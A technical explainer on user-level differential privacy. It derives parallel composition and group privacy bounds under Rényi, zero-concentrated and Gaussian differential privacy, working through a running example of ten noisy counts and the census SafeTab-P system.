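# User-level privacy from Rényi differential privacy: disjoint data, users with several records, and conversion to Gaussian differential privacy

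## Records, users and three ways to state a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics, models and other results drawn from personal data. It limits how much the published result can depend on any one contribution to the data by adding random noise to the computation. Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since used it. Every such guarantee must define what counts as one contribution. Most proofs take it to be a single record, such as a purchase, a taxi trip or a row of a table. But people often contribute many records, so protecting a person requires a guarantee that covers all of that person's records at once. This guarantee can be derived from one for a single record, but each rule for doing so fails under some conditions, and most of the rules lose some precision.

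### Mechanisms, neighbours and the unit of privacy

A randomised mechanism M is an algorithm that takes a fixed dataset D and returns a random output M(D), with all the randomness coming from the algorithm. For example, a coffee shop might count its October sales and add a random number before publishing the total. Two datasets are neighbours when they differ by one contribution. Differential privacy requires M(D) and M(D′) to have similar distributions for every pair of neighbours D and D′, so anyone who sees the output has trouble telling which of the two datasets was used.

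*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (Sato, 2026) describes two common versions of "differ by one contribution". Two datasets are add-or-remove neighbours if one is the other plus one record, and replacement neighbours if they have the same size and differ in the value of one record. If a release is a sum of values between −1 and 1, adding a record changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing one can change it by 2. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so replacement neighbours are two add-or-remove steps apart. Add-or-remove is the default from here on.

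The larger choice is whether the guarantee protects one record or one person. Specialists call this the unit of privacy. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a 2023 draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important to real-world privacy than the numerical privacy parameter. (The institute published the final version in March 2025.) They imagine a shop that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. An attacker knows what everybody else bought and wants to know whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

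Suppose the shop publishes its total with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. Adding or removing one sale shifts the output by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is hard to notice, so a single sale is well protected. The attacker, however, wants the customer's own total, and can find it to within about ten by subtracting the 22 lattes that went to other people. The two hypotheses are more than 34 standard deviations apart. The record-level guarantee still holds, but it covers datasets that differ in one sale, and the two datasets here differ in at least 170. Near and Darais give other examples. Record-level privacy for taxi data hides one trip but not the address a passenger goes home to every night. For smart meters, it hides one reading but not the steady power draw of Bitcoin mining equipment.

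A user-level guarantee takes as neighbours two datasets that differ in all the records of one user. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) puts the two units side by side as distances: the record-level distance between two datasets is the smallest number of record insertions or deletions that turns one into the other, and the user-level distance counts insertions or deletions of one user's records as a single step. If no user has more than k records, then deleting a user takes at most k record deletions. User-level neighbours are therefore at most k record-level steps apart, and that chain of k steps is what makes it possible to derive a user-level guarantee from a record-level one. (Swapping a user's k records for k different ones can take 2k steps, which is the replacement problem again on a larger scale.)

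The cap k must be enforced. Near and Darais describe the usual methods, which keep either the first k records of each user or a random k and discard the rest. A cap that resets every day is much weaker because it leaves habits that repeat from day to day exposed. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) also says that the accounting needs a bound on how many examples a user may contribute, and gives as an alternative an algorithm that treats the user as the unit of privacy from the start. Capping is harder when a record has several owners. For that case, Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, use a distributed algorithm that admits a record only if none of its owners would exceed their limit. Below, every record has exactly one owner.

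### Probabilities: ε and δ

The most widely used statement has two parameters. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0 this is pure ε-differential privacy. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, if an attacker's test raises a false alarm with probability a when the record is absent, it detects the record with probability at most e^ε · a + δ when the record is present. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects a record that is present at most 13.6% of the time.

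A mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's data without any noise satisfies the definition once δ reaches 1/n. The same pair (ε, δ) can therefore describe a mechanism that completely exposes somebody's data or one that never fails so badly, and the pair alone does not distinguish the two. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, made this complaint about Gaussian noise in particular. Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and choosing one point on the curve discards information about how the mechanism behaves.

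The pair (ε, δ) summarises the privacy loss. Write P for the distribution of M(D) and Q for that of M(D′). If the output is y, the privacy loss is log(P(y)/Q(y)), the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the output is under D than under D′. It is zero when the output is equally likely under both, and large when the output is very strong evidence for D. Since y is random, the privacy loss is random too. Steinke (2022) explains in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that its distribution contains all the information relevant to distinguishing P from Q. An (ε, δ) guarantee roughly bounds the upper tail of this distribution, so that the loss stays below ε except with probability δ.

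### Moments: Rényi divergence, RDP and zCDP

Instead of cutting the tail off at one point, one can bound the moments of the ratio P/Q. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_{y∼Q}[(P(y)/Q(y))^α].

A larger α gives more weight to the outputs that would reveal the most, because raising the ratio to a high power makes rare outputs with extreme ratios dominate the average. The divergence approaches the mean privacy loss as α falls to 1 and the largest possible loss as α grows without limit. A bound on the largest loss is pure differential privacy.

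Mironov turned this into a privacy definition. A mechanism satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi differential privacy, or RDP, if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ε for all neighbours. A mechanism usually has such a bound at many orders at once, and the Rényi curve ε(α) collects them. The consequence for an attacker is a limit on how much likelier any telltale outcome can become:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (e^ε(α) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S])^((α−1)/α).

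The RDP bound has no additive term, unlike the (ε, δ) bound, so an outcome that is impossible without the record stays impossible with it. The ε in RDP is a different quantity from the ε in (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and the two are close only when α is very large.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, restricts the shape of the curve. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, reformulated an earlier idea of Dwork and Rothblum in terms of Rényi divergence. A mechanism is ρ-zCDP if

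D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρα for every α > 1 and all neighbours.

The single number ρ then replaces the whole RDP curve. The probability that the privacy loss exceeds ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/(4ρ)), which decays like the tail of a bell curve, so strong evidence for an attacker quickly becomes rare. Using a single number requires the straight-line bound to hold at every order. For mechanisms whose curve bends or is finite only up to a certain order, the RDP curve is the more accurate record.

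### Error rates: the trade-off function and GDP

Neither moments nor the pair (ε, δ) tell a reader directly how often an attacker would be right. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, started from that question. Their attacker sees the output and has to decide whether a given record was in the data. A false positive is declaring it present when it is absent, and a false negative is the reverse. The trade-off function gives the best the attacker can do:

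T(P, Q)(a) = the lowest false negative rate of any test whose false positive rate is at most a.

Higher values mean better privacy. If P and Q are identical, the function is 1 − a, which guessing achieves. The formula needs no assumption about the attacker's method because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test always compares the privacy loss with some threshold.

A trade-off function is a whole curve and hard to report, so Dong and colleagues singled out a family with one parameter. Take a single draw from either N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1), two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie μ apart. The best test declares N(μ, 1) when the draw exceeds a threshold. A false positive rate of a puts the threshold at Φ⁻¹(1 − a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1), and the test then misses with probability

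G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if T(M(D), M(D′))(a) ≥ G_μ(a) for all neighbours and every a between 0 and 1. Deciding whether the record is present is then at least as hard for an attacker as deciding which of the two bell curves a single draw came from. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can keep both error rates down to 7%, and at μ = 6 to about 0.1%, which is effectively no privacy.

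Their paper and Bun and Steinke's both define neighbours by replacement. The privacy definitions work with any neighbour relation, so switching to add-or-remove neighbours changes only the largest shift that one step can cause.

### Using the data again, and using the output again

An employer learns little about any one employee from a count of staff in cancer treatment. If it also sees the count from the week before a certain person joined, the difference may reveal whether that person is in treatment. Steinke uses this example to explain why privacy accounting must include every release that uses the same data. Rényi bounds make this easy because they add up. If one mechanism has the curve ε₁(α) and a second has ε₂(α), the curve for publishing both outputs is ε₁(α) + ε₂(α).

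In Mironov's proof, the joint density of the two outputs is the density of the first times the density of the second given the first. Inside the expectation that defines the divergence, the integral over the second output is at most e^((α−1)ε₂(α)) for every first output. This bound factors out as a constant, and the remaining integral is at most e^((α−1)ε₁(α)). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The argument also covers an analyst who picks the second query after seeing the first answer, provided the bound on the second mechanism holds for every possible first answer. For zCDP the ρ's add, while releases that satisfy GDP with parameters μ₁, …, μₙ together satisfy GDP with parameter √(μ₁² + … + μₙ²).

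Post-processing an output, for example by rounding it, plotting it or feeding it to another program, leaves all these guarantees intact as long as it doesn't go back to the data. Sato's machine-checked development derives this from the addition rule by treating the later computation as a second mechanism that behaves identically whichever dataset went in, so its divergence is zero. Trade-off functions also have a converse, which Dong and colleagues take from a theorem of Blackwell. If one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false positive rate, some post-processing turns the easier pair into the harder one. Rényi divergences have no such converse. A Rényi curve therefore orders mechanisms less finely than a trade-off function does, and a conversion from a Rényi curve to a trade-off function has to allow for worse cases than the mechanism at hand.

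### Gaussian noise in each language

The Gaussian mechanism answers a numerical query q by publishing q(D) plus noise drawn from N(0, σ²). For a given σ, its privacy loss depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest value of |q(D) − q(D′)| over all neighbouring datasets D and D′. For the worst pair, the outputs follow normal distributions with variance σ² and means Δ apart, and the privacy guarantee follows from comparing these two distributions.

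Measured in units of the noise, the centres are Δ/σ apart, and so μ = Δ/σ. For the Rényi curve, Steinke's calculation of the privacy loss is the shortest way in. The logarithm of the ratio of two such densities is a linear function of the output, so the privacy loss is itself Gaussian, with mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. The Rényi divergence of order α is 1/(α − 1) times the logarithm of the expectation of e^((α−1)Z), where Z is the privacy loss. For a Gaussian Z with that mean and variance the expectation is e^((α−1)αρ), and the divergence comes to αρ. Hence

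ε(α) = αΔ²/(2σ²), ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), μ = Δ/σ.

The curve is a straight line, and ρ is its slope. None of the three is an approximation; on the worst pair of neighbours each holds with equality. The same goes for the (ε, δ) curve, which Dong and colleagues and Steinke give in equivalent forms:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For Gaussian noise, μ = √(2ρ), but this formula does not hold for every mechanism with a known ρ. Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, recall that μ-GDP always implies (μ²/2)-zCDP, but the converse does not hold in general, and the correct conversion from zCDP to GDP gives a larger μ than √(2ρ).

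### Ten parts, four records

The privacy accounting uses one example throughout. A dataset is divided into ten disjoint parts. One count is released for each part, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 5. Adding or removing a record changes the count for its part by at most 1, so the sensitivity is Δ = 1. Each user has at most k = 4 records, which may be in one part or spread over several.

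| Statement | Gaussian mechanism | One record in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi curve | ε(α) = αΔ²/(2σ²) | 0.02α |
| zCDP | ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) | 0.02 |
| GDP | μ = Δ/σ | 0.2 |
| (ε, δ) | the curve δ(ε) | δ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ at ε = 0.5; δ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ at ε = 1 |

These values hold for all ten releases together, because each record affects only one of them. If all ten had used the same records, the addition rule would have given ρ = 0.2 and μ ≈ 0.63.

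At μ = 0.2, an attacker who accepts a 5% false positive rate detects the record 7.4% of the time. An attacker who wants equal error rates can get both down to 46%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The Rényi curve gives nearly as tight a bound if one chooses the order well. For an outcome that has probability 0.001 without the record, Mironov's upper bound on its probability with the record is 0.032 at order 2, 0.0078 at order 100, and 0.0021 at order 19, which is about the best the curve can give. The true maximum for this noise is 0.0019, so the loss is small, but keeping it small depends on having kept the curve instead of a single order.

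All of this concerns one record, but a user may have four. Deriving a user-level guarantee takes three steps. First, the maximum rule for disjoint parts gives one record-level bound for all ten releases. Group privacy then extends that bound from one record to k records. Finally, a conversion turns the Rényi bound into an (ε, δ) or GDP statement.

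## Releases computed on disjoint parts of the data

In the running example, the addition rule would give a privacy loss bound of 0.2α for the ten counts, although each record affects only one of them. Parallel composition uses only the largest bound for any single release, which is 0.02α here. If all ten counts were computed on the same data, a total bound of 0.02α would require noise with a standard deviation of about 15.8 instead of 5.

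The rule dates from 2009, when McSherry's *Privacy Integrated Queries* described PINQ, a platform that tracks privacy loss so that analysts without privacy training can query sensitive data. The 2010 version of the paper states the theorem for pure differential privacy. Each mechanism sees only the records in its own subset of the domain, the set of all values a record could have, and the subsets are disjoint. If every mechanism is ε-differentially private, then publishing all the outputs together is also ε-differentially private. The subsets are defined on possible records, so they are fixed before anyone looks at the data.

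### The rule for Rényi curves

Fix a function that assigns every possible record to one of m parts by looking at that record alone. Write D_i for the records of D in part i. Let mechanism M_i have the Rényi curve ε_i(α) for add-or-remove neighbours, and let each mechanism draw its own independent noise. The joint release is M(D) = (M₁(D₁), …, M_m(D_m)), and the claim is that

D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ max_i ε_i(α) for all neighbours D and D′ and every order α > 1.

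Suppose D and D′ differ in one record, which belongs to part j. Let p_i be the density of M_i(D_i) and q_i the density of M_i(D′_i). Because the noise is independent, the joint densities are products:

P(y) = p₁(y₁) · … · p_m(y_m), Q(y) = q₁(y₁) · … · q_m(y_m).

Every part except j holds the same records in both datasets, so p_i = q_i for every i other than j. Those factors cancel in the ratio, which leaves P(y)/Q(y) = p_j(y_j)/q_j(y_j). In the expectation that defines the divergence, the other outputs integrate to 1, and therefore

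D_α(P‖Q) = D_α(p_j‖q_j) ≤ ε_j(α) ≤ max_i ε_i(α).

Swapping D and D′ gives the same bound in the other direction. The first step is an equality, so at any single order, the joint bound is tight if the largest of the bounds for the parts is tight.

Haney, Berghel and colleagues (2025) prove the rule for zCDP slightly differently in *SafeTab-P*, their paper on the algorithm that the US Census Bureau used to publish counts by detailed race and ethnicity from the 2020 census. Their proof uses the fact that Rényi divergences of independent outputs add. The joint divergence is therefore a sum over the parts, and every part that doesn't contain the changed record contributes zero.

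Both proofs need independent noise. If the shop in the example added the same random number to all ten counts, anyone could subtract one output from another to get the exact difference between the two counts. The list of parts must also be fixed in advance and include empty parts. If a program publishes noisy counts only for parts with at least one record, the first record in a part is revealed because it makes a count appear. SafeTab-P uses a master list of population groups that may include empty groups.

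### Later releases that use earlier outputs

PINQ lets an analyst look at the noisy count for one part before deciding what to ask about the next. Ebadi and Sands (2016) pointed out in *Featherweight PINQ* that McSherry's informal argument for taking the maximum did not cover this case. Their formal model avoids it by sending the queries to all the parts at once.

The Rényi proof needs only a small change. The density of output i depends on the earlier outputs as well as on D_i, so the factors become conditional densities p_i(y_i | y₁, …, y_{i−1}). For any fixed earlier outputs, the factors for parts other than j are still the same under both datasets and cancel. We then integrate from the last output backwards, as in the proof of the addition rule. The densities of the outputs after j integrate to 1, and the integral over output j is at most e^((α−1)ε_j(α)). The outputs before j have the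 same distribution under both datasets, so averaging over them leaves that bound unchanged.

As with the addition rule, the bound on M_j must hold for every list of earlier outputs. If the analyst also chooses the noise level after seeing earlier outputs, ε_j(α) must cover the lowest level they might choose. The assignment of records to parts must stay fixed. Suppose the shop publishes a count for customers under 30, looks at it, and then starts the second part at 25 instead of 30. A customer aged 27 is now included in both counts, and the bound for that record is 0.04α instead of 0.02α.

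### Parts with different curves

The ten counts in the example share one curve, so the maximum is trivial. Now suppose one part uses Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, with scale b = 4. For a count with sensitivity 1, Mironov gives its Rényi curve as

ε(α) = 1/(α − 1) · log[α/(2α − 1) · e^((α−1)/b) + (α − 1)/(2α − 1) · e^(−α/b)].

This curve flattens out towards 1/b = 0.25, while the Gaussian line keeps rising. The two cross near order 8.3.

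| Order α | Gaussian part, σ = 5 | Laplace part, b = 4 | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.400 | 0.215 | 0.400 |

The joint bound follows the Laplace part's curve at low orders and the Gaussian part's curve at high orders. Choosing the part with the larger privacy loss at order 2 and using its curve at every order understates the loss at order 20 by almost half. Each record is in only one part, so the combined curve doesn't describe any actual record. Converting each part first and then taking the maximum can therefore give a different answer.

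*Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023) gives a maximum rule at a fixed order for Pufferfish privacy, which protects chosen secrets against attackers with chosen beliefs about how the data arose. As stated there, the rule requires the attacker to believe that the parts are statistically independent. Rényi differential privacy doesn't need this assumption because it compares two fixed datasets, and correlation between people in different parts does not change the distribution of outputs from either one.

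### When one change reaches several parts

Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023), in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions*, prove a version of the maximum rule for pure differential privacy that allows an arbitrary definition of neighbours. The rule holds if moving from a dataset to its neighbour changes the contents of at most one part, and the old and new contents of that part are themselves neighbours in the same sense. Their result covers releases with and without access to earlier outputs. The Rényi proof uses the same two conditions. The other factors cancel because at most one part changes, and ε_j(α) bounds the remaining factor because the old and new contents of that part are neighbours.

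Add-or-remove neighbours meet both requirements if each record's group depends only on that record, but replacement neighbours usually don't. If a customer's recorded age changes from 27 to 42, for example, the record moves to another age group. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give an example with mechanisms that publish the exact size of their input. Replacing a record never changes the size of a dataset, so each mechanism on its own is private under replacement with ε = 0. When the mechanisms run on separate age groups, they publish exact group sizes. These change when a record moves between groups, so the joint release has no finite ε.

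With noisy counts, only two factors fail to cancel, one for the part that lost the record and one for the part that gained it, so their divergences add. In the running example, the total is 0.02α + 0.02α = 0.04α. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove the matching result for pure differential privacy, where the joint ε is the largest sum ε_i + ε_j over two different parts. Their theorem requires each release to satisfy replacement privacy as a function of the whole dataset, and the exact group sizes do not meet this requirement.

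The Census Bureau had to choose between these definitions of neighbours for SafeTab-P, which Haney and colleagues prove is ρ-zCDP for add-or-remove neighbours and 2ρ-zCDP for replacement neighbours. SafeTab-P's software libraries used the add-or-remove definition. Other 2020 census products used replacement, partly because the Bureau publishes the exact national population and wanted to model an attacker who knows the size of the dataset. To calculate the total privacy loss across products, the Bureau must use the same definition for all of them.

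*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that the maximum also holds under replacement if the aim is only to protect each part separately, with neighbours defined inside that part. This hides a record's value within its part, but not the fact that the record belongs there. Alternatively, the data holder can divide the records by something that a replacement does not change. If each record has a fixed row number and the parts are ranges of row numbers, changing the contents of row 17 affects only the part that holds row 17, and Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that the maximum then applies.

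### Parts that depend on other records

The rule can also fail under add-or-remove neighbours if a record's part depends on which other records are present. Suppose a company sorts 100 customers, each with one record, by age and splits them into ten groups of ten. For each group, it publishes the sum of a value between 0 and 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. A new customer, younger than all the others, joins the first group and pushes its oldest member into the second, whose oldest member moves into the third, and so on. If the new customer's value is 0 and the values of the people who move alternate between 1 and 0, all ten sums change by 1. The Rényi divergence of order α is then 0.2α, the same as the bound from the addition rule.

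Clustering can be worse, because adding one record can move many others to a different cluster. Suppose four records lie at positions 0, 4, 10 and 11 on a line, and k-means finds the two clusters that minimise the squared distances to the cluster centres. It groups 0 with 4 and 10 with 11. If a record is added at 100, it forms its own cluster and the other four merge, so the cluster sizes go from (2, 2) to (4, 1). With Gaussian noise, the Rényi divergence grows with the square of each shift, so adding this one record gives a divergence of (2² + 1²) × 0.02α = 0.1α. With a thousand records near 10, about a thousand of them would change cluster, so no fixed bound holds for every dataset.

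Adding one record can weaken the privacy guarantee even when it changes only one part, because the part's old and new contents may not be neighbours. Suppose a part includes a day's sales only if the shop made at least three sales that day. Adding the third sale also brings in the earlier two, so the part's contents change by three records. The count jumps from 0 to 3, and the Rényi divergence is 9 × 0.02α = 0.18α.

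Analysts can easily overlook such dependence when they divide a derived table instead of the original data. Ebadi and Sands also found this case missing from the original argument for PINQ. For instance, an analyst might group purchases by customer and then divide the customers by how many purchases they made. One extra purchase can move a customer from the group with three purchases to the group with four, which changes both counts. McSherry handles this by giving each transformation a stability, the largest number of output records that one input record can change. Grouping has stability 2, because a changed group counts as one group removed and another added.

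An analyst who wants the parts to depend on the data can separately account for the privacy loss from choosing them. They first publish the cut points or cluster centres through a private mechanism, then assign each record by comparing it with those values. Given the published output, each record's assignment depends only on that record, so the maximum rule applies to the second stage, and the addition rule applies to the two stages together.

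Similarly, for each population group eligible for an age table, SafeTab-P uses part of the group's privacy budget to compute a noisy total. It uses this total to choose whether to release only a total for the group or a table of sex by age with 4, 9 or 23 age bands, and then uses the rest of the budget for that release. A table with 23 age bands has 46 cells, but each person is in only one cell, so releasing all 46 noisy counts uses no more of the budget than releasing one.

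### Overlapping parts and maximum overlap

When a record can be in several parts, the Rényi bounds for the releases from those parts add. The proof by Haney and colleagues covers this case. If no possible record is in more than z parts and each release is ρ-zCDP, the joint release is zρ-zCDP. If the releases have different Rényi curves, one adds the curves for all the parts that contain a given record, then takes the largest total over all possible records at each order. In the running example, if some records were in two of the ten parts and none were in more, the bound would be 0.04α.

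In the census, a person who reports Kenyan and Ghanaian ancestry in Texas belongs to a Texas group for each. The form allows at most eight race codes and one ethnicity code, so a person can be in at most nine groups at any one level, such as detailed groups by state. SafeTab-P therefore gives each group a ninth of the level's budget instead of splitting the budget among thousands of groups. It takes the nine from the form because the largest number of groups anyone reported would depend on the data.

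The overlap in an arbitrary list of queries has to be calculated. Smith, Asghar and colleagues (2022), in *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy*, define the maximum overlap as the largest number of queries that a single possible record can satisfy. Their simplest example has three queries: people born in the country who live in postcode A, people who live in postcode A or B, and people born abroad who live in postcode B. The second query overlaps with each of the others, but nobody can satisfy all three, so the maximum overlap is 2.

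Smith and colleagues work with trade-off functions. If two mechanisms on disjoint parts have trade-off functions f₁ and f₂, the joint release is at least as private as the lower of the two at every false positive rate. A trade-off function must be convex, but the lower of the two may not be if f₁ and f₂ cross, so they use the lower convex envelope, the largest convex function that lies below both. For Gaussian differential privacy the curves never cross, so the joint μ is the largest individual μ, which is 0.2 in the running example. If the queries overlap, the joint μ is the largest value of √(Σμ_i²) over sets of queries that a single record can satisfy.

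Checking whether two queries overlap is quick when each query is a list of conditions on separate attributes, because they are disjoint exactly when their conditions on some attribute exclude each other. Finding the maximum overlap of all the queries is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of queries. Checking every pair isn't enough. For example, queries for postcodes A or B, B or C, and A or C overlap in pairs, but no record satisfies all three.

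Smith and colleagues represent the problem as a graph, with a point for each query and a line between any two queries that overlap. Queries that share a possible record form a clique, a set of points in which every pair is connected, so the maximum overlap is at most the size of the largest clique. That size is at most the chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that connected points differ. Queries of one colour are disjoint, so the maximum rule gives one privacy bound for each colour, and these bounds add up.

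The size of the largest clique and the minimum number of colours are both hard to compute exactly. A fast clique search may miss the largest clique, and the data holder would then add too little noise. A fast colouring method may use more colours than necessary, which overstates the privacy loss and reduces accuracy, but the privacy guarantee still holds. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend approximate colouring and accept clique sizes only from exact algorithms.

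Smith and colleagues tried this on nine sets of real queries that the Australian Bureau of Statistics had logged, 883 queries in all. The maximum overlap for the combined list was 563, and the fast colouring method found the exact value for that list and for each of the nine sets. They report the gain as 36%, the drop from 883 to 563. The scale of Laplace noise falls by the same percentage, but the scale of Gaussian noise falls less because it is proportional to the square root of the overlap. In their test with Gaussian noise at μ = 1, the average error fell from 23.7 to 18.9, a drop of 20%. The best of the nine sets had 41 queries with a maximum overlap of 17. The worst had only two queries, which overlapped, so there was no gain.

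### Other meanings of "parallel"

In all of these results, "parallel" means that the releases use disjoint parts of the data, whether or not they run at the same time. Ten releases on disjoint parts, each with the curve 0.02α, can run one after another over a year, and the privacy loss for each record is still bounded by 0.02α. Some papers also use "parallel" for a setting where an analyst keeps several interactive mechanisms open on the same data and switches between them, choosing each question based on all the answers so far. This is usually called concurrent composition. The theorems about it show that interleaving the questions adds no privacy loss, but every mechanism still uses every record, so the curves add. Ten such sessions, each with the curve 0.02α, have a combined curve of 0.2α.

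Breutigam and Reischuk (2026), in *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy*, use disjoint parts under different assumptions. They assume the attacker knows only the distribution from which the records came, while differential privacy protects a record even from someone who knows all the others. The data holder splits the records at random, keeps the split secret and answers each query from a different part. Their bound on δ is an average over the parts, weighted by the chance that the record landed in each one. The maximum rule doesn't need a secret split, so the shop in the example can publish how it assigns records to its ten parts. The rule does require each neighbour step to change only one part, which fails when a user's four records are spread over several parts.

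## From one record to k records under Rényi bounds

Removing a user whose four records lie in four parts changes all four parts at once, so the maximum rule applies only if we break the change into single-record steps. Let D₀ be the dataset without the user, and let D₁, D₂, D₃ and D₄ be the datasets obtained by adding the user's records one by one. Each dataset is an add-or-remove neighbour of the one before it, so the maximum rule bounds the Rényi divergence at each step by 0.02α, whichever part the record goes to.

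In general, the chain has k + 1 datasets, and P_i denotes the distribution of M(D_i). The record-level guarantee bounds the divergence between P_i and P_{i+1} in both directions, and group privacy combines these k bounds into one bound on the divergence between P₀ and P_k. Dong and colleagues let consecutive datasets in the chain be identical, so a bound for k records also covers users with fewer.

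Mironov describes the same chain using stability from PINQ. Suppose a table has one row per user, and a function g unfolds each row into that user's records. Adding a row adds up to k records to the output of g, so g is k-stable, meaning that it turns neighbouring tables into datasets at most k steps apart. A user-level guarantee for M is then an ordinary guarantee for applying g and then M to a table in which each user contributes one row.

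### Why the steps do not add up

For pure differential privacy the steps do add up. The privacy loss between P₀ and P₄ is the sum of the losses along the chain, because

log(P₀/P₄) = log(P₀/P₁) + log(P₁/P₂) + log(P₂/P₃) + log(P₃/P₄).

If none of the four terms can exceed ε, the total cannot exceed 4ε.

Rényi divergence at a finite order has no such triangle inequality. In the running example, each step has a divergence of 0.04 at order 2. If all four records are in the same part, removing the user shifts that count by 4. The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so it is 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, whereas adding the divergences of the four steps would give only 0.16.

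For some mechanisms, even a larger multiplier would not help. *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups* (Fitzsimons, 2026) analyses a release that adds noise in proportion to the count. Suppose the shop publishes a count n with Gaussian noise of standard deviation n/2, and a user's four sales take the count from 9 to 13. At order 2, each one-sale step has a divergence below 0.1 in both directions, but the divergence of the output at 13 from the output at 9 is infinite.

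This happens because the bell curve at 13 is wider than the one at 9, so the ratio of the two densities grows without limit far from the centre. The average of the squared ratio is infinite once the variance of the wider curve is at least twice that of the narrower one. Each step raises the variance by at most 23%, but the four together multiply it by 2.09. So no rule that stays at order 2 can turn four finite bounds into a finite bound for the user.

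### A triangle inequality that changes the order

A weaker inequality does hold if the bounds on the individual steps are at higher orders than the bound on the whole. Mironov states it for any three distributions P, R and Q, any α > 1, and any p and q above 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1:

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ (α − 1/p)/(α − 1) · D_{pα}(P‖R) + D_{q(α−1/p)}(R‖Q).

The proof starts from the integral of P^α · Q^(1−α), which equals e^((α−1)D_α(P‖Q)). Multiplying and dividing by a power of R splits the integrand into two factors:

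P^α · Q^(1−α) = [P^α / R^(α−1/p)] · [R^(α−1/p) / Q^(α−1)].

Hölder's inequality bounds the integral of a product fg by (∫f^p)^(1/p) · (∫g^q)^(1/q). Here f^p is P^(pα) · R^(1−pα), the integrand for the divergence of order pα between P and R, and g^q is the integrand for the divergence of order q(α − 1/p) between R and Q. Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives the inequality.

Both orders on the right are higher than α, and p determines how the increase is split between the two steps. If one step has a pure privacy bound, the other can stay at order α. Mironov obtains D_α(P‖Q) ≤ D_α(P‖R) + D_∞(R‖Q) by letting q go to infinity.

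*Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026), on sampling from complicated distributions, also uses the inequality outside privacy. It takes order 2 and p = 3/2, which gives D₂(P‖Q) ≤ 4/3 · D₃(P‖R) + D₄(R‖Q). If each of the two steps has divergence 0.02α at order α, the bound is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, exactly the order-2 divergence for Gaussian noise when two records shift the same count by 2. Using p = 2 would give a looser bound of 0.18.

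### Doubling the number of records

Mironov's group privacy rule uses p = q = 2 throughout. Start with a record-level bound ε at some order α of at least 4. For two records, the weak triangle inequality at order α/2 gives

D_{α/2}(P₀‖P₂) ≤ (α − 1)/(α − 2) · D_α(P₀‖P₁) + D_{α−1}(P₁‖P₂).

Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so ε bounds both divergences on the right. The fraction is at most 3/2 when α is at least 4, so the total is at most 2.5ε, which Mironov rounds up to 3ε.

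Two records now play the part that one record played before, and the same argument extends the bound from two records to four, then to eight. After c doublings, for k = 2^c records and α ≥ 2^(c+1),

an (α, ε) bound for one record becomes an (α/2^c, 3^c · ε) bound for k records.

The condition on α keeps the order at 4 or more before each doubling, so the final order is at least 2.

For a user with four records, the rule divides the order by 4 and multiplies ε by 9. In the running example, the record-level bound is 0.02α at order α and therefore 0.08α at order 4α. The user-level bound at order α is nine times the latter, or 0.72α, for every α of at least 2. This is 36 times the record-level bound at the same order, with a factor of 9 from the multiplier on ε and a factor of 4 from using the higher order. Whenever the record-level bound is proportional to α, each doubling of the number of records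 multiplies the user-level bound by 6.

Much of this comes from rounding. Starting from order 8, the unrounded factors for the two doublings are 13/6 and 5/2, which give 5.42ε at order 2 instead of 9ε. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) states Mironov's rule for groups of any size g, multiplying ε by g^(log 3/log 2), or about g^1.58. Mironov's proof gives a smaller factor before rounding, so the rule can't be tight in the sense the paper claims, which is that no stronger statement holds for every mechanism. The proof covers only group sizes that are powers of two, so a data holder with at most five records per user must use the bound for eight.

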